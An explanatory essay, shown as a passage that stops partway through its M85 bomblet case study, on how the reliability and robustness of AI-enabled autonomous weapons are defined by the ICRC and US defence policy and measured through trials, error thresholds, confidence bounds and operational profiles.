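# Reliability and Robustness of AI in Weapon Systems: Two Requirements and How Each Is Measured

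## Autonomous weapons, recognition software and weapons testing

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Land mines meet this definition, as do some drones that use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise tanks. Anyone deciding whether to buy, approve or launch such a weapon needs to know its reliability, which is how consistently it functions as intended, and its robustness, which is how well it maintains its performance when conditions differ from those its builders expected, whether by chance or because an opponent has changed them. Both depend on how the weapon recognises a target, and most knowledge of both comes from testing.

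### Which weapons count

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The US military's policy, Directive 3000.09, has nearly the same definition. The directive classifies weapons by what the human operator does, not by how sophisticated the weapon is, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026). A guided missile that finds its own way to a particular target chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous under the directive. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the directive excludes them.

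Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The group adopted its final report, which includes a characterization of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the chair's remarks. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version dropped references to reliability and predictability. In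 November, the treaty's members began a two-year process to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, a generalized description of a type of target based on features such as shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction of travel. Because the profile never describes an individual target, the person who launches the weapon does not choose which object will trigger the strike and, as the ICRC stresses, probably will not know which object it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

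A mine's profile may be just a weight on a plate. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, are also autonomous in some modes. Neither weapon needs AI. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. But according to the ICRC, militaries are loosening those limits by putting AI into targeting, widening the types of target, and developing offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike.

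Autonomy and AI are different, although people often use the words interchangeably. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to get the task done. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns from data without explicit programming. An engineer can write a simple target profile as a rule that a reviewer can read, such as striking any object hotter and faster than set thresholds. According to *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a machine learning system derives its logic from patterns in its training data. People therefore find out what it will treat as a tank largely by testing it.

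### From sensor to strike

In a hypothetical example, a crew launches a loitering munition towards an area four kilometres by five. The munition carries a daylight video camera and one warhead, and its software holds one target profile, for a type of armoured vehicle that the enemy uses. After launch, nobody steers it or approves the strike. It searches for up to thirty minutes, and if it finds no match, it flies to a preset spot and disarms itself.

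The camera turns the scene into frames, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Low sun, dust or distance can leave an armoured vehicle only a few blurred pixels wide, and no later step can fully restore detail the camera did not record.

The recognition software, called a detector, examines each frame and marks any region that resembles the target vehicle. It may mistakenly mark a tractor or miss a real target half hidden by trees.

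A tracker then links the marks from frame to frame, so that ten detections of one vehicle count as a single object with a position and a speed. If an armoured vehicle passes close to a lorry, the track can jump to the lorry.

Then comes the step that engineers usually call the decision. In the example it is a fixed rule: strike if the detector has marked the tracked object in at least eight of the last ten frames, the object lies inside the rectangle, and search time remains. A navigation error can place a vehicle inside the rectangle when it is really outside. (The ICRC objects to saying that a weapon makes a "decision". On its account a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.)

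Finally, the munition dives at the vehicle. At this stage it can fail in the same ways as older weapons, because a gust of wind pushes it off course, the vehicle moves out of its path, or the fuse fails.

An error can also precede the whole chain, because the profile may fit things that are unlawful to attack. Some armies build ambulances on the hulls of armoured vehicles, and a munition that matched such a hull to its profile would be working as its software prescribes. The ICRC's list of what performance depends on accordingly starts with the profile, followed by the sensor, the software and other triggering technology, and the accuracy of the strike.

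Small error rates add up along a chain like this. If each of the five steps worked 98 per cent of the time and failed independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). Independence is doubtful, because dust that spoils the picture will disrupt both the detector and the tracker.

### How a learned detector works

Developers start with training data, thousands of images in which people have drawn a box round each vehicle and attached the correct label. The detector is usually a neural network, a large set of simple calculations arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights that set how strongly each calculation affects the next. At first its outputs are close to random. The training program compares each output with the label, computes a single number for how wrong it was (the loss), and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the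 loss, repeating this many times. The developers then freeze the weights, unless the system is meant to keep learning in use, and the detector is ready for images without labels.

For each region it marks, the trained detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. The score measures how strongly the region resembles what the network learned from its training images to associate with the label. It is not necessarily the probability that the label is correct. Testers have to check whether nine in ten detections that score 0.9 are correct, and the result can differ between types of terrain.

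Unfamiliar objects are a particular problem for recognition software. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), states that AI models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its simplest example is a model that mislabels an object because no such object appeared in training. A detector trained on only a few vehicle types may give a combine harvester a high score for one of them, because a basic design has no separate output for unfamiliar objects.

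Once someone sets a threshold t, the software reports a target whenever the score s is at least t. The missed-target rate is the share of real targets that the software fails to report because their scores are below t, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it reports as targets because their scores reach t. When t is raised, the missed-target rate rises or stays the same, and the false-alarm rate falls or stays the same. Lowering t has the opposite effect.

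Suppose testers show the example detector 100 images of the target vehicle and 900 of other things, such as lorries, tractors and other armoured vehicles. With invented but plausible figures, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Targets detected (of 100) | Missed targets | False alarms (of 900) | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 18 | 83% |
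| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 90 | 52% |

All three rows describe the same detector. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Engineers often plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. Changing the threshold moves the detector along this curve. To reduce missed targets and false alarms at the same time, developers need a better detector or camera.

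Precision also depends on how many other objects the detector examines for each target, even when the software is unchanged. At the middle threshold, the detector finds 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of other objects. Over farmland where it examines 10,000 other objects for every 10 target vehicles, it will report 9 real targets and 200 false ones, so about 4 per cent of its reports will be correct.

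The rule that requires eight detections in ten frames filters out brief false alarms but does much less about objects that resemble the target. If false alarms occurred independently in each frame at a rate of 2 per cent, the chance of eight or more in ten frames would be around one in a trillion. But a tractor that resembles the target in one frame will probably resemble it in the next, because the angle, the light and the tractor have hardly changed.

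When the munition misses a target, the army that launched it wastes a flight or leaves an enemy vehicle intact. A false alarm may lead to an unintended engagement, in which force is used against someone or something the crew did not mean to attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects a user cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC considers reliability in selecting targets critical to complying with that prohibition.

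If the crew sets the threshold very high, the munition may miss most of its targets. It would then have little military use, and the crew may launch several more to make up for it, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces traditionally test a new weapon in two phases. The first, developmental testing, checks whether the weapon meets its specification. Engineers test components, then subsystems, then hardware and software together, and compare the results with the contract's requirements. For the example munition, they might check the camera on a bench, run the detector on recorded images, and see whether it finds the target vehicle at 1,500 metres in the required share of frames.

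Operational testing assesses whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with the weapon in conditions as close as possible to combat. A munition could meet its full specification and still fail this testing, perhaps because tired crews misread the map display and draw the search rectangle in the wrong place, or because the developers recorded all their images in summer and the trial takes place in snow.

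In the US Air Force, developmental and operational testing were separate stages. A system that failed in development went back to its designers, and one that failed in operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies judge that this division served most weapons well for some seventy years but fails for AI, because developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change. The Department of Defense guidebook likewise recommends continuous, overlapping testing across the life of the system. The two questions are still distinct, and both need answering again whenever retraining produces a new model. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, and the Department of Defense manual on operational testing tells testers to allow for different results from repeated training runs.

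Developers may test learned software on the data they used to build it, a danger that older weapons did not have. A model can fit its training images so closely that it does badly on new ones, a fault called overfitting. The manual therefore separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune its settings on the second, called the validation set. They share the third, the test set, with the testers so that both evaluate the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, an independent test set, from the developers, and it has no examples in common with the other three. It must include data unlike the training data so that the testers can see how the model performs under changed conditions. The manual concentrates on supervised learning (training from labelled examples) and leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward)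 until test procedures for them mature.

Suppose the munition reaches the end of such a programme. In each operational trial, an ordinary crew launches it over a range that holds one vehicle of the target type and several other vehicles. The testers record a pass if it strikes the target vehicle and nothing else. It passes 94 trials out of 100. From that count alone, the buyer can't tell whether the munition failed by searching for thirty minutes and disarming itself or by diving on a lorry. The buyer also can't tell how closely the range resembled the places where the weapon will be used, or whether anyone on the ground was trying to fool it.

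## Reliability as consistent function as intended

The munition in the example passed 94 of 100 trials, and its buyer might well call it 94 per cent reliable. Whether that is fair depends on how reliability is defined, and the ICRC's 2018 and 2019 definitions differ in a way that affects how to interpret a test result.

### The ICRC's two definitions

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes the Oxford Dictionary of English, which defines reliability as "the quality of being trustworthy or performing consistently well". For autonomous weapons, the ICRC defines it as "knowledge of how consistently the system will function as intended", meaning without failures or unintended effects. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) repeats the dictionary phrase but drops the word "knowledge", defining reliability as how consistently the weapon will function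 as intended. The ICRC adds that this is in effect a measure of how often the system fails.

The 2018 wording makes reliability depend on what someone knows about a weapon, although a failure rate is a property of the weapon over some set of uses. Suppose two armies use identical munitions in the same way, but only one runs trials. The munitions fail equally often in both armies, yet under this wording the army that ran trials has the more reliable weapon. The other army could catch up by running its own trials, without changing any part of the munition. If the definition is taken literally, even an army that knew for certain that its munition failed every second time would have all the knowledge required.

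The ICRC can hardly have meant that, because in the same section it describes unreliability that is inherent in a weapon's technical design or arises from its surroundings. This makes sense only if reliability is a property of the weapon in use. Perhaps the wording follows the definition of predictability just before it, which is knowledge of how a system will probably function and what effects will probably result. The word "knowledge" fits there because predicting is something people do.

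The 2019 version is better for testers, because they can estimate a failure rate. But the older wording captures something a commander needs, because a commander can't use an unknown failure rate to decide whether to launch. In its 2018 writing on ethics, the ICRC described predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intent with the outcome of an attack.

The dictionary phrase also combines two qualities, performing consistently well and being trustworthy, and a weapon can have the first without the second. To be trustworthy, a weapon must deserve reliance, and that takes evidence as well as performance. The untested munition may work superbly, but its army has no good grounds for relying on it. The ICRC's own definition leaves out trustworthiness and replaces "well" with "as intended", so a weapon can satisfy it even if the intended function was unwise.

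### Over which uses, and intended by whom

How consistently a weapon functions depends on which uses are counted. Suppose the munition passed all 60 of its trials in clear air and 34 of its 40 trials in haze. Its overall pass rate is still 94 per cent, but its rate in haze is only 85 per cent. An army that expects to fight in a hazy river valley should plan on 85 per cent, while one that expects clear desert air can hope for better than 94.

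The ICRC does indicate which uses it has in mind when it discusses the law. For the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, the test in the ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons is whether users can employ a weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Neil Davison, the ICRC adviser who prepared both of the earlier reports, had used a similar test in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office. His test covered all circumstances in which a state intends and expects to use the weapon. If a government intended the munition for open country only but expected hard-pressed units to launch it over villages, the word "expects" would require legal reviewers to consider the villages too.

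In discussing the danger to civilians from a strike on the wrong target, the ICRC considers reliability in the specific circumstances of use. Commanders want this figure most, but it is the hardest to obtain because testers will probably have run few or no trials in the same combination of terrain, time of day and visibility.

"As intended" could refer to the intentions of the specification's author, the developers or the commander, which are usually the same. But suppose friendly troops are driving captured enemy armoured vehicles inside the search rectangle, and the munition strikes one. This matches the intentions of the specification's author, who required strikes on vehicles of that type, and of the developers, who wanted a detector that recognises the type. However, it kills friendly troops, whereas the commander intended to destroy enemy vehicles.

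The ICRC's texts support both answers. In 2019 it put the word "malfunctions" in brackets after "failures", which suggests that function is judged against the specification, because nothing in the munition malfunctioned. Its 2018 concern with linking the user's intent to the outcome suggests that function is judged against what the commander intended.

If the commander's intent is the standard, testers can check only whether an autonomous weapon struck the kind of vehicle the commander wanted to strike. The commander had no particular vehicle in mind, so testers can't compare the target struck with the target intended, as they could with a soldier firing a rifle at a person. They have to write down the intended kind beforehand, including exceptions that the target profile may be unable to express, such as captured vehicles or ambulances built on the same hull as the targets.

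Testers have to make this kind of choice even when a trial is uneventful. Suppose the munition fails to detect the target vehicle, flies to its preset spot and disarms itself. The testers in the example record a failure because the detector didn't work, even though the disarming function did. A range safety officer might record a success because the munition harmed nobody. Either result is defensible if the testers state in their report which rule they applied.

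The last part of the definition, "without unintended effects", is ambiguous. On a wide reading, it covers harm done by a weapon that worked perfectly, such as when a munition strikes the right vehicle and the blast also kills a family nearby. On a narrow reading, it covers only the effects of a fault in the weapon. The ICRC doesn't explicitly choose between these readings, but one of its examples fits only the narrow one. In 2019 it wrote that an anti-personnel mine might be highly reliable because it always detonates under a certain weight. If that mine kills a passing shepherd, the soldier who laid it probably did not intend the death, which would count against the mine's reliability on the wide reading. Under the narrow reading, a reliability figure leaves out harm to bystanders from a weapon that functions correctly, so a buyer has to ask for that information separately.

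### The engineering definition

Engineers commonly define reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time, under given conditions, and they often express it as a probability. The ICRC comes close to this in its 2019 discussion of testing, where it treats reliability as the "probability of failure". (Strictly, an engineer's reliability is one minus that probability.)

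The engineering definition requires somebody to fill the gaps in the ICRC's definition. A written requirement replaces intention, and the given conditions specify the set of uses. For the example munition, the completed definition might require it to strike a vehicle of the specified type and nothing else, within thirty minutes of launch, in daylight, over open farmland, with visibility of at least three kilometres.

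The time limit matters even though a detector with frozen weights doesn't wear out, because the longer the munition searches, the more tractors it comes across. If its chance of diving on a wrong object were 0.1 per cent in each minute, the chance would be about 1 per cent over ten minutes and about 3 per cent over thirty. Storage time matters too, because a munition may spend years in a crate, with an ageing battery, before its only flight.

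A weapon can be reliable under this definition even if the requirement it meets is a bad one. For example, a munition that destroys an ambulance built on the same hull as its target may have performed exactly as required. The choice of stated conditions can also make a weapon look more reliable than it would be in war. If a manufacturer persuades the buyer to add "without enemy interference" to the conditions, it may then truthfully report a higher figure, but for a situation that the army will seldom meet in war. The ICRC's phrase "as intended" is vaguer, but it allows a commander to object to a result that nobody intended, even when the weapon met its requirement.

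### Reliability and predictability

A weapon can function as intended every time without its user knowing what it will hit. The ICRC made this point in 2019 by distinguishing two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing how the system carries out its task, and in the broad sense, it means knowing what will result from activating the weapon in a particular circumstance.

An anti-personnel mine may be highly reliable, since it always detonates when something heavy enough presses on it. It is also highly predictable in the narrow sense, because its process is so simple. Yet the soldier who lays it doesn't know who or what will set it off, or when. According to the ICRC, this broad kind of unpredictability is why the mines have had indiscriminate effects in most places where armed forces have used them. Those effects led states to ban the mines by treaty in 1997.

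The ICRC's other example is a loitering weapon that searches for radars. It may be very reliable, always detecting a radar signature, flying towards it and detonating. Its process is also predictable, since it attacks only when it detects a specific type of signal. But the user doesn't know which radar it will strike, when or where it will do so, or whether civilians will be nearby.

The ICRC notes that a system may also be predictable in its general functioning and likely effects but fail frequently. It gives no example, but a batch of old artillery shells would fit if one in five failed to explode. The gunners would still know where they were aiming and roughly what an explosion would do.

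The difference matters in practice because unpredictability and unreliability have different remedies. The ICRC recommends reducing unpredictability by shrinking the search area and the search time. If the crew of the example munition cut the rectangle to one square kilometre and the search to ten minutes, they could survey the ground beforehand and might know every vehicle on it. The detector would be no better at distinguishing a tractor from an armoured vehicle, though it would encounter fewer tractors. A better detector would make the munition more reliable over the full rectangle, but the crew still wouldn't know which vehicle it was going to hit.

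Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe predictability as a spectrum from entirely predictable to completely unpredictable, and doubt that either extreme will occur in practice. In November 2026, Anews reported, the ICRC again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The spectrum complicates such a ban because states would have to agree on where along it the ban begins. The ICRC has said that reliability is also a matter of degree and that no weapon is perfectly reliable, including those that people control directly.

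The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), published in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, that a system must be predictable before anyone can call it reliable, because you can hardly rely on it in a situation where you can't tell what it will do. This seems to directly contradict the ICRC's examples, but I suspect most of the conflict is over what the words mean.

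Wood means predicting how the system will behave. The mine's behavior is easy to predict, but its user can't foresee who will step on it.

It is disputed whether a system can be reliable if nobody understands how it works. Wood points out in a note that assault dogs and human soldiers are opaque in this way and may still be highly reliable. If he is right, a long record of correct behaviour can support a judgement that a system is reliable, even without narrow predictability in the ICRC's sense. This applies to neural networks, because developers can count their errors far more easily than they can explain them. However, such a record is evidence of reliability only in situations like those it covers.

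### Reliability and accuracy

The ICRC's position paper separates a system's reliability in selecting a target from its accuracy in striking that target. The example munition could select the right vehicle every time but land five metres short, or it could mistakenly select a tractor and hit it precisely.

A detector's accuracy is how often its output is correct. Its reliability is how consistently it functions as intended, so consistent errors do not make it reliable. At the middle threshold, the example detector raised 18 false alarms on 900 images of other objects, a rate of 2 per cent. Suppose all 18 images showed one make of tractor, which the detector marks as a target every time. The rate would be the same if the 18 images showed many kinds of object and the errors came from temporary lighting conditions. If reliability meant only consistency, the detector would be more reliable in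 the tractor case. The definition includes "as intended" to exclude this result, because the detector was not intended to mark tractors as targets.

The pattern of errors still matters to the crew, because the munition's ten-frame rule removes most scattered false alarms but not those caused by one make of tractor. But once somebody discovers this, the crew can decline to launch where farmers use that make, and the developers can add pictures of it to the training data. If the enemy discovers it first, they can use the tractors as decoys.

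Wood uses anti-radiation missiles as a real example of a weapon that errs predictably. These missiles generally lock on to the strongest radio source within their search cone, and most cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. If both are present, the missile may well strike the civilian one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who launched the missile in the wrong place, not the missile's reliability. That is fair when the missile follows so simple a rule, since its users can know in advance where it will go wrong. It is less fair to the crew of a weapon with a learned detector, because they can't be negligent about an error if neither they nor the developers have discovered it.

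### Interference by an enemy

The ICRC does not set a separate requirement of robustness in any of these passages. It deals with enemy interference under reliability, though not always in the same way. In 2018 it listed deliberate hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and cyber attacks among the causes of unpredictable and unreliable operation, alongside software errors, biased algorithms and accidents with no clear error.

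The ICRC's 2019 wording separates reliability and robustness slightly more. It says that AI's vulnerability to adversarial tricking "amplifies" the core problems of predictability and reliability, and it treats tricking as an additional complication for testing. It mentions research in which small stickers on a stop sign led image recognition software to classify it as a speed limit sign. Most people on city streets, it observes, aren't trying to fool self-driving cars, but a user in war can assume that the enemy is constantly trying to fool the system.

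In its position paper, the ICRC argues that dangers such as hacking, spoofing, deceptive countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, which are less common in peacetime, make the operation of autonomous weapons in armed conflict "inherently less reliable". This sentence appears in both the original text of October 2025 and the edition of March 2026. The ICRC bases the claim on how wars work, without citing failure rates or estimating how much less reliable the weapons would be. Still, the claim gives the buyer of the example munition reason to suspect that the 94 per cent figure, measured on a range without an enemy, is too high.

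The ICRC did not add robustness to its requests later that year either. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it urged states, without success, to keep a requirement that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also wanted to keep a duty to test in realistic and variable operational environments. Testers could disagree about whether "realistic" includes an opponent who jams and deceives, or only physical conditions such as rain and mud.

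Blanchard and colleagues likewise list malfunctions and adversarial attacks together among the things that add to the hazard of an autonomous weapon. That is reasonable for estimating total danger. Whether adversarial interference is a kind of unreliability is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how testers measure each.

### Reliability for a given task and user

Wood's main argument is that a weapon's reliability can be judged only for a given task in the hands of a given user. He begins with a rifle and the simplest measure, how often it jams. The rifle may rarely jam in a laboratory, but jam more often in a temperate forest, more still in a tropical one, and most in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can change the jamming rate within an hour, so no single score between 0 and 1 can express the rifle's reliability across these conditions.

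Wood argues that reliability also depends on the user, because it requires predictability, and predictability depends on who is predicting. A dog's owner, for example, can predict behavior that a stranger can't. The user's skill matters too. A trained marine who clears sand from the breech may get better results from a rifle in the desert than a novice gets in a laboratory. Similarly, an autonomous weapon needs people to maintain it, arm it, repair its software and counter enemy jamming, and their skill affects how it performs.

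Reliability does depend on the task and conditions, and the engineering definition already accounts for this. No single score can cover all purposes, but testers can report a score for each set of conditions, as with the figures for clear air and haze.

Wood's discussion of users mixes two claims. The first is about maintenance and use. A marine who cleans a rifle makes it jam less, and a careful crew that wipes the munition's lens and draws the rectangle in the right place lowers its failure rate. Operational testing with ordinary crews detects this effect. The second, in the example of the dog's owner, is about prediction, and predicting a jam doesn't prevent it. A rifle that jams once in 500 shots does so whether or not the person holding it knows the figure. Wood makes much the same mistake as the ICRC did in 2018, by treating what someone knows about a weapon as a property of the weapon.

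Knowing the conditions in which a weapon is less reliable helps a crew choose when to launch it, but doesn't make it more reliable in those conditions. A crew that knows the munition passed every trial in clear air but only 85 per cent of those in haze can wait for the haze to lift, and may then see hardly any failures. A crew that doesn't know this, and launches in the same mix of weather as the testers did, should expect about six failures in every hundred launches.

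Autonomy also limits the rifle comparison. The marine can clear a jam and keep shooting, but the munition's crew can do nothing after launch. Their skill can only help before then, and it can't protect them from a weakness nobody has discovered.

Wood concludes that assessments of reliability will not support blanket conclusions about autonomous weapons, but his argument does not establish this. Even if reliability depends on the task and the user, there may be tasks for which no user gets an adequate result. The ICRC suggested one in 2018: identifying enemy combatants, whose status changes if they surrender or are wounded. It thought it highly doubtful that anyone could program a weapon to do this. Whether anyone could is an empirical question, and the answer may be no.

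His advice on comparisons is more useful to a buyer. He recommends comparing people who use an autonomous weapon with people who use older ones, rather than comparing a machine's score with a human's. For the example munition, a buyer would send the same crews to the same range with the guided missile they already have, and count how often they hit the target vehicle and nothing else.

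## How reliability is measured

The example munition flies once and destroys itself, so testers can't run one copy until it breaks. They launch many copies, count the successes, and work out what level of reliability the count supports.

### Trials of a one-shot weapon

R is the probability that a munition succeeds on one launch, under stated conditions and a stated definition of success. If s of n trials succeed, the best single estimate of R is s/n, which here is 94/100. Another hundred munitions from the same factory would probably give a slightly different count, so testers also report a confidence bound, which is a limit on R at a stated level of confidence. For 94 successes in 100, the lower bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 88.5 per cent. If R were equal to that bound, 94 or more successes would occur in about one test of 100 munitions in twenty.

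The arithmetic is simplest when no trial fails. If the trials are independent, a munition succeeds n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. To claim a given R at confidence C, testers need enough trials that a munition below that R would rarely get through them all, which means Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

rounded up to the next whole trial.

| Success probability claimed | Confidence | Trials needed with no failure |
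|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 2,995 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the claimed failure rate. Claiming a failure rate one-tenth as high therefore takes ten times as many trials, and each trial uses up a munition.

Each failure during testing raises the number of trials needed. In *M85*, their study of a cluster bomblet, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) calculated that a claim of 99 per cent reliability needs 473 trials if one fails, 628 if two fail and 773 if three fail. They suggest that testers who see a failure can continue to the next number, but this gives the weapon a second chance to pass. A weapon that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test. If testers who see one failure may continue to 473 trials, that chance rises to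 about 7.6 per cent. Testers avoid this by fixing the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand.

King and colleagues also describe 95 per cent confidence as a less than 5 per cent probability that the claim is false. Strictly, it means that the test passes a substandard weapon at most 5 per cent of the time. If a buyer tested 100 designs that all fell just short of the required reliability, about five would pass, and the claim would be false for all five.

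### Systems that run for hours

Patrol drones and ships' defensive guns operate for long periods and return to service after repair. Engineers measure the reliability of such systems by the mean time between failures, which is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If a fleet of drones flies a total of 500 hours and has five failures, its mean time between failures is 100 hours.

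The usual model assumes that the chance of failure in each hour stays constant. The probability of running for time t without a failure is then

R(t) = e^(−t/θ),

where θ is the mean time between failures. With θ at 100 hours, a drone has a 90 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour patrol but only a 37 per cent chance of running for 100 hours. The name misleads people here, because most drones will fail before they reach the "mean time". To show a given θ at 95 per cent confidence, testers need about three times that many hours without a failure, though several drones can share the hours.

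A constant failure rate suits many electronic parts in mid-life, but not batteries and bearings, which wear out. It also suits recognition software poorly, because the software has to process more objects in an hour over a market town than in an hour over the sea. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend measuring exposure in a unit that fits the system, such as miles, hours on task, or the number of calls one program makes to another. They complain that operators rarely record exposure, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate. They also warn that failures in service may vary more than simple models predict.

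### Growth curves

A weapon in development fails often, and its developers fix the problems they find. A reliability growth curve plots failures against test time to show whether the fixes are working. One common curve has the form N(t) = λt^β, where N is the number of failures up to time t. Failures arrive at a steady rate if β is 1 and become less frequent if β is below 1.

Suppose λ is 2 and β is 0.5. The system fails 20 times in its first 100 hours, 40 times by hour 400 and 60 times by hour 900. The average over those 900 hours is one failure every 15 hours, but by hour 900 the current rate has fallen to one every 30 hours. If the trend holds, the rate will reach one every 50 hours at hour 2,500.

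The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook extends the method to autonomous systems as "performance growth curves". Testers plot major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, and use the trend to see whether a system is lagging and when it might reach a suitable level. The guidebook cautions that testers may choose the wrong curve or estimate it badly, and that most of the models do not account for changes in the environment. That last limitation is serious for the example munition. If trials begin in July and end in November, when the trees are bare, the curve will probably improve even if nobody has changed the munition. A separate curve for each set of conditions would avoid this.

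Pan and colleagues count retraining as a repair in a growth curve. But unlike replacing a cracked bracket, which leaves the camera unchanged, retraining a detector on dusty images may change all its weights, and the new version may miss vehicles in snow that the old one found. Plotting the results by version would at least show any drop in reliability.

### Missed targets and false alarms

Testers measure detection probability per target over a whole search, with the tracker and the eight-in-ten rule included, because a detector's scores on single images don't directly give the munition's chance of finding a vehicle. A detector that marks a real target in 90 per cent of frames, independently each time, meets the rule in about 93 per cent of ten-frame stretches. If dust cuts the detection rate per frame to 60 per cent, the share of stretches that meet the rule falls to about 17 per cent.

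Testers count false alarms per hour or per area searched, not per target, because they may happen where there is no target. In the earlier illustration, a 0.1 per cent chance each minute of diving on a wrong object comes to 0.06 false alarms an hour. If the munition covers its 20 square kilometres in half an hour, that is 0.0015 per square kilometre. A faster aircraft with the same detector would have a higher hourly rate but the same rate per area, so area is the better measure for a weapon that sweeps across country. For a sentry gun watching one road, the hourly rate makes more sense. Either figure needs a note of how many tractors and lorries were in the area.

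A buyer should set a separate limit on false alarms, because a single pass rate lumps them together with harmless misses. Developers could raise the pass rate by making false alarms more likely. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold t from 0.6 to 0.3 raises detection from 90 to 97 per cent, which looks like an improvement when the range contains only one target. If the range also contains ten other vehicles and any false alarm counts as a failure, the same change cuts the pass rate from about 74 per cent to 34, assuming independent errors. The number of other vehicles the testers choose to include can therefore change which threshold scores better.

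When a weapon is launched over an area with no targets, detection probability doesn't matter and every strike is a wrong one. The buyer might therefore require both a detection probability of at least 0.90 and no more than one wrong strike in 1,000 flights. Showing that the weapon meets the first requirement takes 22 trials without a failure, at 90 per cent confidence. The second requirement, which limits the more harmful error, takes 2,995 at 95 per cent confidence.

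### One munition, two operational profiles

An operational profile lists the conditions in which an army expects to use a weapon and how often it expects each to occur. Suppose further trials show that the munition succeeds in 98 per cent of cases in clear air, 92 per cent in dust and 70 per cent when the vehicle is partly hidden. Its overall reliability is the average of these rates, weighted by each condition's frequency in the profile.

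| Condition | Success rate | Share in open country | Share in wooded country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 70% | 30% |
| Dusty | 92% | 20% | 30% |
| Partly hidden | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall reliability** | | **94%** | **85%** |

For open country, reliability is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.94. The same calculation for the wooded mix gives 0.85, so the failure rate rises from 6 per cent to 15 per cent with no change to the weapon.

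The profile also affects how precisely testers can estimate each rate. If they run 100 trials in the open-country proportions, only ten will have a partly hidden vehicle. Seven successes in ten give an estimate of 70 per cent, but the lower bound at 95 per cent confidence is 39 per cent. If the true rate were that low, reliability in the wooded country would be about 73 per cent. An army that may fight among trees should run more trials with partly hidden vehicles than their expected share suggests, then weight the results by the profile.

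The weights themselves are forecasts about a war that hasn't happened, and no number of trials will make them more accurate.

### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

The M85 is a cluster bomblet with a mechanical fuse and no AI. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and opens in the air. Each bomblet should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off seconds later. Manufacturers and several governments quoted a failure rate below 1 per cent. Britain assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent when it fired more than 100,000 of them in Iraq in 2003.

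King and colleagues compared test results with what clearance teams found after Israel used M85 bomblets in southern Lebanon in 2006. The best test was Norway's, in the same year. Norwegian gunners fired 192 shells on to a gravel range, and 104 of the 9,408 bomblets failed to explode, a rate of 1.11 per cent. Even on the range, this overall rate depended on how many shells were fired with each propellant charge. The rate was 0.92 per cent with the weaker charge and 1.47 per cent with the stronger one, which spins the shell faster and puts more stress on the bomblets.

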